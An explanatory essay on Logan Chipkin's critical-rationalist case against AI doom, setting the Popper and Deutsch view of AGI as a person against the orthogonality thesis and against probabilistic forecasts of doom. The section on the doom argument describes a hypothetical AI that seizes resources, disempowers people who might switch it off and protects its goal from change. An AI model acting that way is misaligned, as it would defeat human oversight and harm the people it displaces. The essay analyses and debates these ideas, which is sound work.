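# Logan Chipkin's critical-rationalist case against AI doom

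## Who is Logan Chipkin, and what ideas does he argue from?

Logan Chipkin is an American writer and podcaster who argues from the philosophy of Karl Popper and David Deutsch. He co-founded Conjecture Institute, a nonprofit that promotes that philosophy, and is its president. Popper (1902–1994) held that knowledge grows by guessing and criticism, never by proof or by generalising from data, and his followers call this view critical rationalism. Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, based a theory of personhood on it.

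Some critical rationalists use these ideas to argue against forecasts of AI doom, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control caused by advanced AI. They believe an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could think about anything people can, would be a person and not an alien device pursuing a single goal. They regard forecasts of doom as prophecy, and they think it is a mistake to align such a mind with human wishes or to pause AI research.

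### Career and works

Chipkin has a BA in physics and a master's in biology, according to *Logan Chipkin*, his author page at the online magazine Quillette, which has published five of his pieces. He has also written for the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British philosophy publisher whose *Logan Chipkin* profile lists his subjects as science, philosophy, economics and history. On an undated personal page, Chipkin described his daily work as making educational material for a Bitcoin startup and developing better ways to fund science. He added that you can try to persuade people out of bad ideas, or simply build around them.

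Chipkin started a podcast, *Fallible Animals*, in 2019. It ran until 2023 and has 23 episodes. He introduced critical rationalism in the first three episodes and then moved on to physics. Seven episodes are mainly about constructor theory, Deutsch's proposal to express the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. Deutsch appeared on the podcast twice. The last six episodes are readings of essays from Chipkin's first Substack newsletter, on subjects including thermodynamics, money and the Catholic Church's part in the origins of science. He also linked in the show notes to essays he had written for the magazine Areo and the Libertarian Institute.

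Chipkin posted twelve times in his second newsletter, *Logan Chipkin's Substack*, between October 2024 and June 2025. Six of those posts are chapters on the history and content of classical mechanics, and one, written with the podcaster Arjun Khemani, attacks restrictions on skilled immigration. The rest are mostly news of his books and Conjecture Institute.

The institute named its first fellows in March 2025. Its podcast began that May, when the writer Brett Hall interviewed Chipkin about the organisation's purpose (Conjecture Institute, 2025). The institute now has a publishing arm, a film and podcast studio, and a "university" that offers online courses and supports research in physics. Its advisers include Deutsch and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Chipkin has stayed close to physics in this role too, interviewing the physicists Vlatko Vedral in November 2025 and Chiara Marletto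 in January 2026 for the podcast. In February 2026 the institute released a course module by Chipkin on reason, which covers how people come to adopt ideas.

The institute invites enthusiasts to Rat Fest, a yearly philosophy conference in Philadelphia that reached its fourth edition in 2025. The science journalist John Horgan, who attended that September, explained in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* (2025) that "Rat" is short for rationalism. The people who call themselves rationalists in debates about AI belong to a different movement, which grew up around the website LessWrong and favours Bayesian epistemology, the view that beliefs should carry probabilities and change as evidence comes in. Many of them take AI doom seriously. The Conjecture Institute is also distinct from Conjecture, a London company that works on AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and conduct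 fit what people intend or value. A profile on the EA Forum lists Connor Leahy, one of the better-known people warning of doom, among the company's founders in 2022.

Chipkin shares credit for two books. *The Sovereign Child*, on parenting without coercion, is chiefly the work of Aaron Stupple, who co-founded Conjecture Institute with him. The institute credits the book to Stupple "with President Logan Chipkin", and Taking Children Seriously credits it the same way in the title of its review. By Chipkin's count, it had sold 18,000 copies by January 2025. He is a full co-author of *Lords of the Cosmos* (Khemani and Chipkin, 2025), a book about human progress and its place in the universe, which the institute published in October 2025. He and Khemani expanded it from the script of their documentary of the same name.

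Little of this is about AI. None of the 23 podcast episodes is about the dangers of AI. The closest is the eleventh, with Carlos De la Guardia, whom Chipkin introduced as an amateur AGI researcher and musician. But its advertised topics were how to live by critical rationalism, how to disagree productively, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. None of the twelve newsletter posts is about AI either.

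Chipkin, Stupple and David Kedmey signed a fundraising letter for 2026 that contains two short remarks on AGI. They list "creativity in artificial general intelligence" among the subjects on which Conjecture Institute is correcting humanity's errors. They also report that De la Guardia, by now one of their fellows, is using their theory of knowledge to work out how an AGI could be created. Neither remark is an argument about doom, but they show that Chipkin is raising money for an organisation that backs an attempt to build an AGI, which is hard to reconcile with thinking that such a machine would probably kill everyone.

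Others associated with his institute have discussed the subject at greater length. Hall interviewed De la Guardia about his research in July 2025. That November, another of the institute's advisers, the former Conservative member of the European Parliament Daniel Hannan, discussed "doomerism" and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to make AI risk a serious topic. An unsigned profile of De la Guardia, which Conjecture Institute released in August 2026, rejects the idea that more computing power or better language models will lead to AGI. The institute also plans a volume of essays on AGI. Deutsch and his other followers therefore provide more of the detailed reasoning about AI, but their claims are not necessarily Chipkin's.

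### Popper: conjecture and criticism

Popper's theory answers an old puzzle. Scientists state laws that are supposed to hold everywhere and always, yet they have only ever made a finite number of observations. However many of those agree with a law, the next one may not, so observation can't prove it. Popper's response was to stop asking for proof. A theory, on his view, begins as a guess, and nothing about where it came from makes it trustworthy. What scientists can do is look for its mistakes. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he wrote the process as a short scheme:

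$$P_1 \rightarrow TT \rightarrow EE \rightarrow P_2$$

Someone meets a problem ($P_1$), proposes a tentative theory ($TT$), and tries to eliminate its errors ($EE$) by argument and experiment. This always leads to a new problem ($P_2$) and, with luck, a better theory, so the process has no final step. Conjecture Institute summarizes this by saying that knowledge grows "via conjecture and criticism", and applies the idea to politics, child-rearing and the creation of artificial intelligence as much as to science.

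The history of the solar system, Chipkin's case study for his third episode, shows how it works. Copernicus guessed that the planets circle the Sun. Kepler tried to fit Mars to a circular orbit and found that his best attempt missed the observed positions by about eight minutes of arc, a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Rather than dismiss so small an error, he gave up circles and eventually arrived at ellipses. Newton then explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also corrected Kepler, because planets pull on one another and so stray slightly from perfect ellipses. For a Popperian, the important point is that someone had to think of forces. They don't appear in a table of planetary positions, so Newton's law isn't a summary of Kepler's data.

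Popper also used criticism to distinguish science from everything else. A scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could in principle contradict it. Horgan (2023), in *The Popper Paradox*, calls this falsification principle "quite useful", though after interviewing Popper in 1992, he thought him a strangely dogmatic opponent of dogmatism. The principle is harder to apply than it sounds, because a failed prediction shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, and working out where takes another round of conjecture. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and guessed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found that planet, Neptune.

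### Deutsch: people as universal explainers

Deutsch kept Popper's method and put explanation at the centre of it. Most of this circle start from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In it, as Horgan recounts, Deutsch credits the Enlightenment with spreading the habit of proposing explanations, criticising them and replacing them with better ones, and he argues that progress made in this way need never stop. He thinks the greatest threat to this progress is the belief that we have reached a final answer, or could. Deutsch calls himself an optimist. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* explains that his optimism is the claim that problems can be solved, not a prediction that the best outcome is the likeliest.

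Deutsch argues that no problem is beyond human minds because people are universal explainers, meaning minds that can, in principle, understand anything that can be understood. He thinks there is no higher grade of mind, and *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". He counts any universal explainer as a person, whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

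The argument uses ideas from the theory of computation. According to the Church–Turing thesis, named after the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, one simple kind of machine can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can. An ordinary laptop is such a machine, if one ignores the limits on its memory, so with enough time and storage it can do any calculation that a supercomputer can. Deutsch adds the physical claim that a universal computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as one likes. Since a brain is a physical object, a computer with the right program could do whatever a brain does when it understands something. If some other being understood something with its own physical brain, that would also be a computation, and our brains could in principle carry it out.

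That supports a good part of Deutsch's argument, but not all of it. He also needs people to have a program that can come up with every explanation, and being able to run every program doesn't guarantee that. A phone is a universal computer too, and it doesn't understand anything. The best evidence that people have such a program is how far human understanding has reached beyond what our ancestors needed to survive. People who evolved to find food and avoid predators have worked out what stars are made of. This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that we could find every explanation. Critical rationalists wouldn't expect a proof, and would treat the claim as a conjecture that has survived some criticism.

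The words "in principle" also limit the definition, which doesn't specify how long an explanation will take to find or whether anyone will pay for the search. Horgan makes a similar complaint about the book. He argues that physics has slowed down partly because taxpayers won't fund ever-larger particle accelerators, and optimism doesn't remove that obstacle.

Critical rationalists use the concept to divide what other people call intelligence into two levels. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, places both dogs and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, on the lower level. It argues that a dog's knowledge came from evolution and AlphaGo's came from its programmers, who did the creative part. The claim about AlphaGo is disputable, because the program improved by playing against itself and found strong moves that its programmers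 did not know. The post concludes that no AI can stand at a higher level than humans, who are already on the upper one. It grants that an AI may have more memory and better hardware, but argues that people extend their own with pencils and computers.

Deutsch and most AI companies mean different things by AGI. Most companies mean a system that matches people at most cognitive work, so they could measure progress towards it by counting the tasks a system can do. Deutsch means a program that is a universal explainer, and a long list of completed tasks wouldn't settle whether a system is one. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AGI is near while agreeing about everything today's systems can do.

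### The argument for doom

The argument Chipkin opposes starts from the other picture of intelligence, as the ability to get results. Suppose a company builds a system far better than any human at planning, science and persuasion. Its goals come out of a training process that nobody fully understands, so they may not be the ones its makers wanted. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares's episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), centered on "alien drives" of this kind, in systems that engineers grow more than they design. Greater intelligence would not fix the goals if the orthogonality thesis is right. This thesis, named by Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. The system would then be an optimizer, pursuing a fixed goal by whatever means work best. Nearly every goal is easier to reach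 with more energy, materials and computing power, and without people around who might switch the system off. One question for Connor Leahy's episode of the same podcast, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), was whether people could simply turn off an AI that got out of control. So a very capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to disempower whatever stood in its way. Even if it hated no one, humans would lose control, and perhaps their lives, because they were using resources that it could use for its own goal.

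Critical rationalists can accept much of this argument. Deutsch agrees that AGI is possible, and nothing in Popper rules out disaster. But they disagree that the AI's goal would stay fixed, since a mind that can understand anything could presumably also understand, criticise and abandon its own aims.

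## Would an AGI be a person or an alien optimizer?

In *Lords of the Cosmos*, Khemani and Chipkin describe humanity as able to create any object that the laws of physics allow, and creativity as the only means of ending suffering. Those are claims about people. Deutsch supplies the argument that extends them to machines. He treats an AGI as "just another kind of person", according to DYEL's *AGI*, a short entry on a podcast's website. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

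1. Explaining is a computation, so a computer with the right program could do it as well as a brain.
2. Explaining doesn't come in grades. A mind either can, in principle, understand anything that can be understood, or it can't explain at all.
3. People can explain. So an AGI would have no kind of thought that is closed to us, and no superintelligence could stand to us as we stand to dogs.
4. An AGI could explain and criticise its own goals too. So it would not be stuck with the goal its makers gave it, and the orthogonality thesis is false for minds of this kind.

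Most people who worry about AI doom would accept that brains compute. (The physicist Roger Penrose is a well-known dissenter.) They disagree with Deutsch about whether the ability to explain is all or nothing, and about what a mind would do if it could criticise its goals.

### Is there anything above a universal explainer?

The blogger behind Deep Dish, a former "doomer", lists the usual premises of the case for AI doom, including that there is no reason to think the human brain is the upper limit of intelligence. People often defend this premise by picturing a ladder of intelligence, with mice near the bottom, chimpanzees higher up and humans higher still, and arguing that it would be odd if the ladder happened to end with us.

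Deutsch thinks there is no such ladder, and that chimpanzees don't explain anything at all. He compares the change that gave our ancestors' minds the ability to explain things to one in the history of numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers get larger, but ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write every whole number, and no other system could write more of them. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls both changes jumps to universality.

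The comparison explains how a ceiling could exist without treating humans as a special case, but it doesn't show that we have reached it. We can prove that ten digits are enough because we know exactly which numbers they have to cover, whereas nobody has a list of all possible explanations to check against the human mind.

An AGI might also be able to hold much more in mind at once than a person can. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. A mathematician can understand their strategy and verify any one configuration, but nobody can hold the whole proof in mind. Deutsch could fairly answer that understanding has never required this. Still, a mind that could take in the whole proof at once might notice connections that we would miss for centuries, so even a difference of quantity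 alone could be enormous.

### What speed and numbers add

Deutsch's followers think minds differ in practice. DYEL's *Universal explainers* describes real differences in speed, memory and inclination. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished between a mind faster than ours, a large collective of minds, and a mind of higher quality. Deutsch's argument rules out only a mind of higher quality.

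Suppose a company builds an AGI that thinks like a capable scientist but 100 times as fast, and runs 10,000 copies of it for a year:

$$10{,}000 \text{ copies} \times 100 \times 1 \text{ year} = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ person-years}$$

A research institute with a thousand staff would need a thousand years to do that much thinking. Each copy would live through a year of thought every 3.65 days. A government that took three months to respond to something the copies had done would give each copy 25 years to prepare, even if the copies only had thoughts that a human could follow.

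A million person-years of thinking wouldn't produce a million person-years of results, though. Experiments take time, and cells don't divide faster because the biologist is in a hurry. If a tenth of a project consists of waiting that nobody can shorten, a scientist who thinks 100 times as fast will finish it only about nine times as soon:

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/100} \approx 9.2$$

Copies of one mind may also share its blind spots. That should matter to a Popperian, who thinks progress depends on someone noticing mistakes. These are good reasons to lower the estimate, but there is still plenty to worry about.

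Critical rationalists reply that whatever hardware helps an AGI will help people too. Eventually it might, but a program can move to a faster chip in minutes, and nobody knows how to do that with a brain. One question for Leahy's episode of Clearer Thinking was how feasible it would be to build a system as intelligent as a human but no smarter. On Deutsch's view, that is the only possible kind of AGI if "smarter" refers to what a mind can understand. But if it refers to how much the system gets done in a week, an AGI would very soon pass human level.

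Being universal explainers has not always protected people from one another. When Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, everyone present was a universal explainer. The Spaniards had steel, horses and knowledge of earlier conquests. The Incas could have understood all of it, but they didn't have enough time.

### Recursive self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, which could then design a better one itself. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and others call it recursive self-improvement. People who predict doom use this idea to explain how an AI could go from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority before anyone reacts.

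If Deutsch is right, the process can't produce ever higher kinds of mind, because there are none. It could still produce ever faster ones. Suppose an AGI needs a year to find a way of doubling its own speed. At the new speed it needs six months for the next doubling, then three months, and so on:

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

In theory, its speed grows without limit within two years. No real machine could do that. If each new version also takes a month to build and test, and that month doesn't shrink, its speed can double at most twelve times a year, which would still multiply it by 4,096. If building takes a year because the new version needs a new chip factory, its speed doubles less than once a year. Later doublings may also be harder to find than earlier ones. So whether an explosion is likely depends mostly on factories, experiments and how soon good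 ideas run out, and the theory of universal explainers is little help with these.

The argument does include a useful warning that more thinking isn't the same as more knowledge. Astronomers who took circular orbits for granted and thought 100 times as fast might just have added circles to their models 100 times as fast. No formula gives the rate at which people make guesses as good as Kepler's idea of elliptical orbits. But this is a reason to be unsure how fast an AGI would improve, not to be confident that it would improve slowly.

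### Could it give up its goal?

Deutsch's rejection of the orthogonality thesis is more ambitious than his claim about superintelligence, because it concerns what an AGI would want. The standard example of the thesis is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. To overcome human resistance, it would have to invent technologies, predict what people will do and persuade some of them to help. Deutsch holds that a mind creative enough to do this would be a universal explainer, able to have new ideas about any subject, including the value of paperclips.

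*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) contrasts an AGI with a chess program. The program plays to win because that is all it can do. An AGI might play because it enjoyed the game, aim for a position it found amusing, or refuse to play. People can similarly override the drives evolution gave them. Some go on hunger strike, and some monks stay celibate for life, because of ideas they have come to hold.

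Bostrom and others answer that an AI that wants paperclips will judge any proposed change to its goals by how many paperclips would result. Since it would make fewer if it stopped wanting them, it would have a reason to protect its goal, even if it understood every objection. Understanding why other people find paperclips pointless doesn't oblige it to agree, just as you can understand why someone loves stamp collecting and feel no urge to start.

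Much depends on whether a goal is an idea like any other or part of the mechanism that selects among ideas. A mind can criticise and drop the first kind, but criticism may never change the second. Humans seem to have both kinds. A hunger striker, for example, overrides hunger but still feels it. Deutsch also believes in objective moral truth, so he regards bad goals as errors that a good enough critic could discover. Someone who doubts this, or who thinks a mind could discover a moral truth and not care, has much less reason to accept the last step of his argument.

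Even if Chipkin is right, an AGI that can revise its goals could revise them for the worse. Several leaders of the Khmer Rouge were universal explainers who studied in Paris, where they read, argued and changed their minds about how people should live. Their rule in Cambodia then killed between one and a half and two million people in under four years. They lost power because the Vietnamese army drove them out, not because they changed their minds again.

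A critical rationalist would say that such regimes are dangerous because they suppress criticism, and that open societies are better at finding their mistakes. That is plausible, but it makes safety depend on institutions that can restrain a person who has gone wrong, and it isn't obvious that ours could restrain 10,000 fast-thinking people who agreed with one another. Even if an AGI would be a person, it could be either good or a tyrant.

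Some people on the other side of the debate start from a similar picture. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* is concerned with systems that can quietly plan for outcomes in the world and then bring them about. It notes that humans, and some groups of humans, are the only known examples, which puts the feared AI in the same class as human minds and leaves today's language models outside it. Both sides can therefore expect a dangerous AGI to resemble us in how it thinks, but they disagree about whether it would care about similar things.

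Another gap in the argument is that a thing doesn't have to be a person to be dangerous. The smallpox virus can't explain anything, yet it killed something like 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. People eventually defeated it by creating knowledge, as Deutsch would expect, but that took thousands of years. An AI system that could find weaknesses in computer networks or design pathogens, without understanding anything in Deutsch's sense, might do a great deal of harm before people stopped it. Deutsch's argument covers only universal explainers, so it doesn't apply to such a system.

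### Why Deutsch doesn't expect AGI from language models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a vast amount of human writing. Its makers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Deutsch's objection to treating such a system as a step towards AGI predates these systems. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argued that we should judge whether a program can think by who created the knowledge in its answers, not by how convincing its conversation is. If the programmer created that knowledge, the program is only passing it on. The obvious creators of the knowledge in a language model's answers are the millions of people who wrote its training text.

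He also thinks that improving ordinary AI and building an AGI are opposite projects. Engineers improve a model by making it better at meeting targets they have chosen, whereas a person chooses problems and may reject the target. Popperians deny that anyone gets theories by generalising from data, so they don't expect more training data to make a system start creating explanations. According to Conjecture Institute's profile of De la Guardia, his attempt to build an AGI is based on universality, problem-solving and explanatory knowledge.

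The weak point is that Deutsch already accepts that one mindless process, evolution, creates knowledge. Evolution produced the eye by varying genes and keeping what worked. Reinforcement learning also varies behavior and strengthens what works, and the engineers often don't know the solution in advance. So a critic can ask why enough reinforcement learning shouldn't eventually produce creativity as well. Deutsch can say that evolution's knowledge isn't explanatory, since a bird's genes build a wing without containing a theory of lift. But evolution also built human brains, which do contain such theories, so a blind process has produced explainers at least once. That leaves open whether reinforcement learning could do so too.

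### The evidence from mathematics

Work in mathematics has made it harder to say that AI only passes on what people already know. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed recent AI-assisted mathematical breakthroughs in an August 2026 episode of Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why*. An earlier result, from May 2025, is simple enough to explain here.

It concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with four rows and four columns takes 64 ordinary multiplications by the schoolbook method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that needs only 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind built around its language models, found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The company says this was the first improvement on Strassen's method for that case in 56 years. AlphaEvolve's language models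 propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the basis for more changes.

If nobody had found the method before, it could not have been in the training text. The answer to Deutsch's own question, who created the knowledge, then seems to be the machine, which is awkward for his argument. A defender could correctly point out that people had posed the problem, but a doctoral student who solves a problem suggested by a supervisor still gets the credit for solving it. A better reply is that a computer can check whether a proof is valid, while physics and history have no comparable test. A system working on mathematics can therefore make a vast number of attempts and discard the failures, much as AlphaGo could learn from who won.

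This reply creates a problem for a Popperian, because Popper described the growth of knowledge as making guesses and eliminating the bad ones. Even with a proof checker to reject bad ideas, something still has to come up with the good ones. The defender therefore has to say that real creativity involves more than guessing and eliminating errors, such as finding a problem worth solving or telling a deep explanation from a merely correct answer.

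People chose AlphaEvolve's problem and decided how to score its attempts. But many human researchers spend their careers on problems that someone else chose, and Deutsch counts them all as universal explainers.

He does have good reason to distrust a list of completed tasks. Mitchell warned about the difficulty of assessing intelligence using the example of Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s. Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until a psychologist found that he was reacting to tiny movements his questioners made without realising. Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't ask their subjects what they are thinking. The example is more relevant to claims that a model which solves one kind of problem must understand things in general than to AlphaEvolve's result, where no questioner had the answer to give away.

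Deutsch has accepted a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put to him at an event in Berlin in September 2025. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity and could say how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch said he thought that would convince him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Both tests require a new explanation of the physical world, and neither comes with a proof checker to verify the answer.

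If a language model passed, Deutsch would be wrong about language models but could still be right that an AGI is a person. To count against his view of goals, a system would have to create new explanations in many fields, discuss objections to its own aim intelligently, admit that it couldn't answer them, and keep pursuing the aim for years anyway. His claim that no mind is higher than ours is harder to test. The best evidence against it would be a machine-written theory that kept making correct predictions but that no human could understand, even after long study. A defender of Deutsch could still say that we hadn't studied it for long enough.

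## Are forecasts of AI doom prophecy, as Popperians say against rationalists and effective altruists?

LessWrong rationalists attach probabilities to their beliefs, and many effective altruists use such probabilities to compare threats to humanity. The two movements overlap considerably, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rationalist community*, and members of both have made numerical forecasts of doom. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of its prospects) within a hundred years. He put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at one in ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, has put the chance that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone at 99.5 percent.

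In *The Race to Save The Human Race* (December 2020), Chipkin argued that people can best prepare for dangers nobody has foreseen by acquiring knowledge general enough to use against many of them. He hoped for a theory that would let us work out a vaccine from any virus's genetic code, and later for one that covered every biological threat. He also warned against confusing such preparation with mass coordination, since a single company might build the defence that stops an asteroid while billions of other people work on other problems. Ord's numbers, which are meant to show which threats deserve attention first, can only cover threats that someone has already thought of.

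Chipkin's examples included viruses, asteroids and climate change. The direct charge that forecasts of AI doom are prophecy comes mainly from Deutsch and others in Chipkin's circle. By prophecy they mean claims about the future that depend on knowledge nobody has yet created, an idea they took from Popper.

### Popper's argument

Popper was arguing against Marxists and others who thought that history follows laws which reveal where it is going, a belief he called historicism. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core is short:

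1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The reason for step 2 is that if we could say today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. Deutsch gave the podcaster Joe Walker an example in *Against Bayesianism*. Someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity. If a magician had revealed that nuclear power was coming, the forecaster might have predicted that people would burn much less coal and oil. That would also have been wrong, because nobody in 1900 could foresee an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

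The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his distinction between a conditional prediction ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") and an unconditional prophecy ("Y will take place"). Scientific laws give us conditional predictions. Popper explained that astronomers can drop the "if" and predict eclipses centuries ahead only because they know where the Sun, Earth and Moon are now, and because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions. Societies are neither isolated nor repetitive. When AGI arrives depends on ideas that researchers haven't had yet, and what happens afterwards depends partly on defences that nobody has invented.

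A 2025 post on the main discussion site for effective altruists applies this argument to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research within a few years. The post's author, who seems to be a commenter there who calls Chipkin a friend, had believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, until Deutsch's work changed their mind. The post borrows many examples from a long critique by Brett Hall and concludes that forecasting the growth of knowledge is impossible in principle, however statistical the method looks. In the author's view, admitting that the dates may be wrong doesn't help, because the forecaster still assumes that the outcome is inevitable.

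One reader agreed with most of this but objected to the post's claim that the forecasters had cynical motives, and the author withdrew it. The same reader considered Deutsch's arguments promising guesses and wanted more academic philosophers to examine them. The author had not yet seen a substantial critique of *The Beginning of Infinity*. Another commenter, who said Deutsch had mentored him for ten years, shared a list of his own critical essays, one of which has "historicism" in its title.

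### How much does it rule out?

Popper wrote in the same preface that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only so far as new knowledge may affect them. So it works much better against a forecast of physics in 2100 than against a forecast of next year's harvest.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and don't know now, then we can't know it now, but that doesn't tell us how much of it there will be. The article imagines a professor who announces that his students won't know some of the answers in an exam, because it's impossible to know the answers you don't know. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam has any questions they can't answer. The article still expects many surprises, as history suggests we should. Popper's claim is then a very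 good conjecture, which should be enough for a Popperian, but it's weaker than "impossible in principle".

People can also foresee that someone will discover something without knowing what it will be. You can be fairly sure that a friend will finish a crossword even if you don't know the answers. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. It did, with some changes of pace, for about half a century, even though the later doublings needed inventions that nobody had made yet. Popper would have called this a trend rather than a law, and warned that a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. But he didn't deny that trends are useful, and chip designers who planned around Moore's trend did well.

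Some warnings about technologies that don't exist yet have also turned out to be right. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that a uranium bomb was feasible. Nobody knew how to build one, and they greatly underestimated how much uranium it would need, but they were right that it could be built. Deutsch can reply that their prediction was legitimate because it rested on the physics of nuclear fission. He told Walker that a legitimate prediction follows from a good explanation, one whose rivals have failed under criticism.

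A forecast of doom isn't prophecy if a good explanation supports it. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed. They also restrict the claim to AI built with something like today's techniques and understanding, so it doesn't depend on guessing what people will discover. The charge of prophecy fits a date for AGI much better than this claim. Brett Hall discusses the book in *AI and Philosophy of Science* and complains that almost nobody in AI thinks the philosophy of science is relevant. To answer Yudkowsky and Soares, though, a Popperian has to show that they are wrong about how a trained system gets its goals and whether it would keep them.

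Deutsch even admires one dated forecast. In conversation with Walker, he praised a book that predicted the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984. He liked it for explaining why the system couldn't last, and noted that it was off by only five years. Its author, the dissident Andrei Amalrik, thought a war with China would bring on the collapse, but that war never came. If Amalrik's forecast was respectable, a forecast about AI can't be prophecy just because it concerns a whole society and names a year.

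### What does a probability of doom mean?

Rationalists often ask one another for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Deutsch accepts probabilities when a known physical process produces them, as shuffling does with a pack of cards. He told Walker that we can calculate the chance of an asteroid from the asteroid belt hitting Earth in the next thousand years, but not the chance of one arriving from the Oort cloud, far beyond the planets. When Walker asked whether estimates like Ord's should help us to set priorities, Deutsch said "absolutely not", though he thinks much of Ord's book is good argument. He likewise writes in *The Beginning of Infinity*, as quoted on the website noah's notes, that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it.

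One reason is that somebody has to think of the possibilities before assigning probabilities to them. People in 1900 had no probability for nuclear power, not even a low one, because it hadn't occurred to them. Walker mentioned that Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, thought the theory made sense only in "small worlds", where you can consider every possible outcome before acting, as in a card game but not an economy. A Bayesian can add a category called "something nobody has thought of", but it's hard to say how likely that is, or what evidence should make it more likely.

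Popper and the philosopher David Miller published a more technical objection in 1983. Suppose someone rolls a die where you can't see it, and your theory is that it shows a six. You then learn that the number is even. The chance of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, so the evidence seems to support the theory. Popper and Miller divide the theory into two claims that together amount to "it's a six". The evidence proves one of them, "it's even or it's a six". The other, "it's odd or it's a six", is supposed to be the part that goes beyond the evidence, and it becomes less likely:

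$$P(\text{odd or six}) = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad P(\text{odd or six} \mid \text{even}) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

They proved that the same thing happens whenever uncertain evidence leaves a theory unsettled, and concluded that evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond it. Deutsch agrees, and told Walker that he and a colleague had spent several years trying to write a clearer version. A Bayesian can accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. "It's odd or it's a six" became less likely only because you ruled out the odd numbers, but the chance of a six doubled.

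In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, Liron Shapira took the Bayesian side against Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, hosts of the podcast *Increments*. Bayesians usually say that probabilities are for making decisions. Someone who can spend a million dollars to prevent a billion-dollar loss has to judge whether the chance of the loss is above one in a thousand, even if they never write the number down. A Popperian can reply that writing it down adds nothing to the person's reasons and makes a guess look like a measurement. Ord and Yudkowsky weren't answering exactly the same question, but their numbers are so far apart that you would learn more by asking why they disagree than by averaging the two.

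### The forecasting record

Bayesians can point to people who are good at this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on questions about wars, elections and economies, most of which had answers within a year or so. He used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the forecast and the result:

$$(p - o)^2$$

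Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. The best volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did much better than that and continued to in later years. The forecasting site Metaculus now runs contests between professional forecasters and AI systems. Deutsch told Walker that he didn't know Tetlock's research, but Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, considered whether superforecasters show that subjective probabilities can track objective ones.

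The superforecasters' record counts against Deutsch's view that a probability needs a known physical process behind it. Nobody knows of such a process for elections, yet when good forecasters say 70 percent, the event happens about 70 percent of the time. The record barely weakens Popper's argument, because most of the knowledge that will decide a question about the next three months already exists. A commenter on Shapira's debate pointed out that it matters whether a forecast concerns the near or distant future. Good scores on elections also can't validate anyone's P(doom), because doom can happen only once and nobody would be left to score the forecast.

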